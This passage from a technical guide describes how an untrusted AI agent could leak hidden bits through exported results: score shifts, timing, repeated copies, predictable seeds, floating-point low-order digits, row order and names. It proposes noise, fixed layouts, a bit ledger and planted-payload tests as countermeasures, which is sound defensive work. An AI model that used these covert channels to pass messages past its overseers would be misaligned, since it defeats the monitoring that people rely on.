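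| | Fuzzy time | Probabilistic partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Under 10 bits per second in tests, true capacity unknown | From nearly 700 bits per second down to zero, in proportion to the time spent competing |
| Main cost | 5% to 6% of processor time, and no accurate clock | Less memory traffic for any one busy processor |
| Random bits needed per second | Over 1,400 | 100 |
| What it protects | All timing channels | The shared connection only |

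Hu's team got the figure of 10 bits per second by writing a pair of programs to exploit the channel and measuring how fast they ran. Gray pointed out that such a test gives only a lower bound on the channel's capacity, because a cleverer attacker might do better. He tried but failed to calculate the capacity under fuzzy time. Partitioning was easy to analyse, but making it secure greatly reduced performance. By Gray's roughly linear relationship, a limit of 10 bits per second allows competition only 1.5% of the time. With four processors, one that could otherwise have had the whole connection would get about a quarter of it.

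An exporter could copy partitioning by releasing each score exactly with some probability and withholding it otherwise, but adding Gaussian noise would work better. Releasing a 5-bit score one time in ten leaks half a bit on average and keeps a tenth of the scientific information. Gaussian noise at k = 1 also leaks half a bit if the sender can shift a score by one standard error, but it keeps half of the information.

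*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a way to protect a computer that receives messages from a less secret one. The sender needs acknowledgements to know that its messages arrived, but a malicious program on the secret computer can leak information to the sender through their timing. The Pump, designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, is a trusted device between the two computers that stores the messages and sends the acknowledgements itself after random delays. The average delay follows the secret computer's recent response times, so honest users should notice almost no slowdown.

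Kang and Moskowitz estimate that a Pump that can store n messages divides the worst-case capacity by n. If an acknowledgement takes at least a millisecond, the limit without random delays is 1,000 bits per second, and storage for 100 messages lowers it to 10 bits per second. They based the estimate on three ways to exploit the device, and relied partly on judgement for one of them. They had not yet built or simulated the Pump.

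They rejected uniformly distributed delays for the same reason uniform noise is a bad choice for scores. If everyone knows the longest possible delay, a sender who waits longer than that can signal without error. They chose exponential delays, which have no maximum. Moskowitz and Miller (1992), in *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel*, had already calculated the capacity of a simple channel with such delays, in which the sender makes a reply take either one or two clock ticks. By their formula, an average random delay of one tick cuts the capacity from 0.69 to about 0.24 bits per tick.

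An agent can also convey information through when its results are exported. If it can choose the minute of the week in which its table appears, it has 10,080 options, which can convey 13.3 bits. Publishing on a fixed schedule removes that choice and has fewer drawbacks than random delay, because readers of a research table can usually wait.

### Repeated exports averaged together

The most common way to undo noise is to average several noisy copies of the same score. At k = 3, a sender who can shift a score by one standard error can leak 0.08 bits. If the exporter publishes that score four times with fresh noise each time, averaging the copies raises the leak to 0.27 bits. With 100 copies, the noise in the average is only 0.3 standard errors and the leak is 1.8 bits.

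Copies of the same result may be hard to recognize. A baseline score may appear in every weekly table. An accuracy and an error rate contain the same information, and so do a count and a percentage. Scores for ten categories of question together give a second measurement of the overall score. A sign of such copies is that the exported values would be equal, or would add up, without the noise.

The remedy is to draw noise once and reuse the result, as the advertising system of Tiwari and colleagues does with its labels. For numbers, the exporter should store and repeat the noisy value it published, not just reuse the noise. If the agent revised a score from 80.00% to 80.25% and the exporter added the same noise to both, the published values would differ by exactly 0.25 points, revealing the true change. The same happens when several scores share one draw. A revised score therefore needs fresh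 noise and counts as a new export. People outside can calculate error rates and totals from the published values, which reveals nothing further.

### Noise that the sender can predict or influence

Gray warned that fuzzy time would lose much of its effect if attackers could predict the random intervals or determine them later. Gray also noted that Hu's team had accepted a weaker random number generator to get enough random data. Machine-learning researchers make this problem worse by habitually fixing the random seed so that others can reproduce their results.

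A short seed is almost as bad as a known one. If 1,000 scores can each take 32 values, they can carry 5,000 bits without noise. If the exporter generates all its noise from a 32-bit seed, the noise can hide at most 32 of those bits, however large the noise is.

Statistical tests will not reveal this fault. In *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fed increasingly damaged random data to IBM's privacy software and ran a million queries with each version. Their tests detected a change in the published values only when about one bit in every 8 to 16 had been tampered with. They also caution that a detectable change does not necessarily break the privacy guarantee. A break that the tests miss is more worrying for an exporter, since a high-quality generator will pass every such test even if the agent knows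 its seed.

The exporter should take its randomness from a cryptographically secure generator on a machine that the agent cannot reach, and should never release the seed. It should draw the noise only after the number is final, because an agent that could see the noisy value and resubmit could keep trying until the noise happened to suit it. With noise of three points and 100 attempts, the best draw would typically land within 0.03 points of the value the agent wanted. To prevent this, the exporter should draw noise once per accepted number and show the noisy value only outside the agent's environment. Repeated submissions or exporter restarts in the log are a warning sign.

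### Low-order digits that survive the addition

The capacity formula assumes that noise can take any value, but computers store fractions to about 16 significant digits, and the numbers they can store are closer together near zero. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. When a program adds noise to 1, the result is always a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, but when it adds noise to 0, the result is the noise itself, which may not be. Any output that is not a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ therefore proves that the true value was not 1.

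Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, discovered this kind of weakness and found it in all four general-purpose privacy systems then available. Even with Laplace noise of scale one million, a single output had an almost 40% chance of showing with certainty which of two neighbouring counts, 100 or 101, was true. Such an output can carry about 0.4 bits, while the capacity formula would allow less than a trillionth of a bit. Mironov used the flaw to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, while the system's accounting showed almost no loss of privacy.

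Trying to fix this by rounding the noise before adding it can make matters worse. If the exporter adds noise in whole points to a score of 80.25%, every possible result ends in .25. On a test of 1,600 questions there are 16 possible scores per point, so the unchanged fraction reveals four bits of the original score. Mironov showed that rounding the sum instead works, provided that the rounding steps are about as wide as the noise and the program also limits the range of values.

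That repair loses precision. *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* gives the example of ε = 1/32, where Mironov's method can publish only multiples of 32. Several software libraries used other repairs, and Haney and colleagues found that three of them still leaked. At a noise scale of 1, about a quarter of their outputs ruled out one of two possible inputs. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) avoids fractions by adding whole-number noise to whole-number data. However, *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) recounts that the time a program takes to draw such noise can leak information about the noise.

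Kalinin and Pagh (2026), in *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*, in effect add Gaussian noise and then round the result to a randomly shifted grid. The random shift removes the bias of ordinary rounding, and it can be public. Rounding after the noise is post-processing, so the Gaussian mechanism's privacy guarantee still holds. In their experiments on training models, the method took 3% to 7% longer than adding ordinary noise.

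For accuracy scores, the exporter can use a simpler method and add whole-number noise to the count of correct answers. On 1,600 questions, one percentage point of noise is 16 answers. The exporter can then round the noisy score to the nearest half point, which raises the noise variance by about 2%. Rounding bias is negligible as long as the rounding step is no more than about twice the noise's standard deviation.

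Using whole numbers also prevents a related error in totals. Mironov describes a sum of about a billion numbers in which accumulated rounding made the computed total change by 129 when one entry changed by 1. Noise scaled to an assumed sensitivity of 1 would be far too small.

A published score with 15 decimal places is suspicious. A more reliable check is to run the exporter many times on two nearby inputs and look for outputs that only one of them can produce.

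### Choices that noise does not touch

Adding noise to the numbers doesn't limit the information that the rest of the table can carry. If the agent chooses the order of the rows, four rows can be arranged in 24 ways, so their order can carry 4.6 bits. The order of ten rows can carry 21.8 bits, and that of twenty can carry 61. If the table can have anywhere from 1 to 32 rows, the number of rows can carry 5 bits. If the agent can leave any of four scores blank, the pattern of blanks can carry 4 bits, and if it can choose any ten letters for a model's name, the name can carry 47.

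These leaks can easily reveal more information than all the scores. They can occur through any feature of the output that differs between exports and wasn't fixed in advance, including decimal places, captions and error messages. The owner should therefore fix the whole layout before the experiment starts, including the row order, the names and the number of digits. The exporter should reject any table that doesn't match, so that the agent can only decide whether a table appears. That choice leaks at most one bit per scheduled release.

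### A running ledger of bits

Since leaks add up over a project, the owner needs to keep a running total in a ledger. Each line records the most information that one release could leak, and the exporter stops when the total reaches the limit. The invented ledger below has a limit of 10 bits and assumes the agent can shift any score by one standard error.

| Request | Calculation | Bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
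| Four scores at k = 1, which the agent could withhold | 4 × 0.5 + 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The same table again, from the store | No new information | 0 | 3.0 |
| A chance to correct one of the four scores, with fresh noise | log₂ 5 + 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| An exact alarm for safety failures | 1 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Twenty scores at k = 3, which the agent could withhold | 20 × 0.076 + 1 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| Permission for the agent to order those twenty rows | log₂ 20! | 61 | Refused |

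The correction conveys more information than an original score did on average, because the agent also chooses whether to make a correction and which score to change. Even without the new number, there are five possibilities: no correction, or a correction to one of the four scores.

The ledger should record, beside each entry, the assumed limit on how far the agent could shift the score, so that the owner can recalculate if the assumption proves wrong. If the agent could shift scores by three standard errors, the first four scores carried up to 6.6 bits, not 2. Agents that could cooperate should share one ledger, since they could split a payload between them. The number of bits in each entry must also be an upper limit from a formula, rather than a leak measured in a test, like Hu's 10 bits per second.

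### Testing with planted payloads

Tests can still reveal faults that the formulas miss. The owner writes a stand-in for the dishonest agent, gives it random bits to hide, and sends its results through the real exporter to a test receiver. The bits should contain nothing secret, and the output should stay inside. The receiver should have every advantage a real one might, including access to the honest results.

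Suppose the test sender moves each of 10,000 scores up or down by one standard error, according to the payload, and the exporter adds noise at k = 3. If everything works, the receiver should guess 63% of the bits correctly, give or take half a percentage point. A result of 65% or more would suggest that the noise is smaller than intended, and a result of 75% would suggest that it is about half the intended size.

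Other runs should test for particular faults. In one, the sender changes each score by only one question in 1,600, which affects just the last digit. With noise of three points, the receiver should be right about 50% of the time, so a success rate of 55% would mean that low-order digits are getting through the noise. In others, the sender submits the same score many times, restarts the exporter, or tries to reorder the rows.

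If the receiver does better than the ledger allows, there is a fault somewhere in the system. A result within the limit shows only that this sender and this receiver failed to exceed it. The owner should repeat the tests whenever the exporter's software changes, because the flaws that Haney and colleagues found were in code written to fix earlier flaws.
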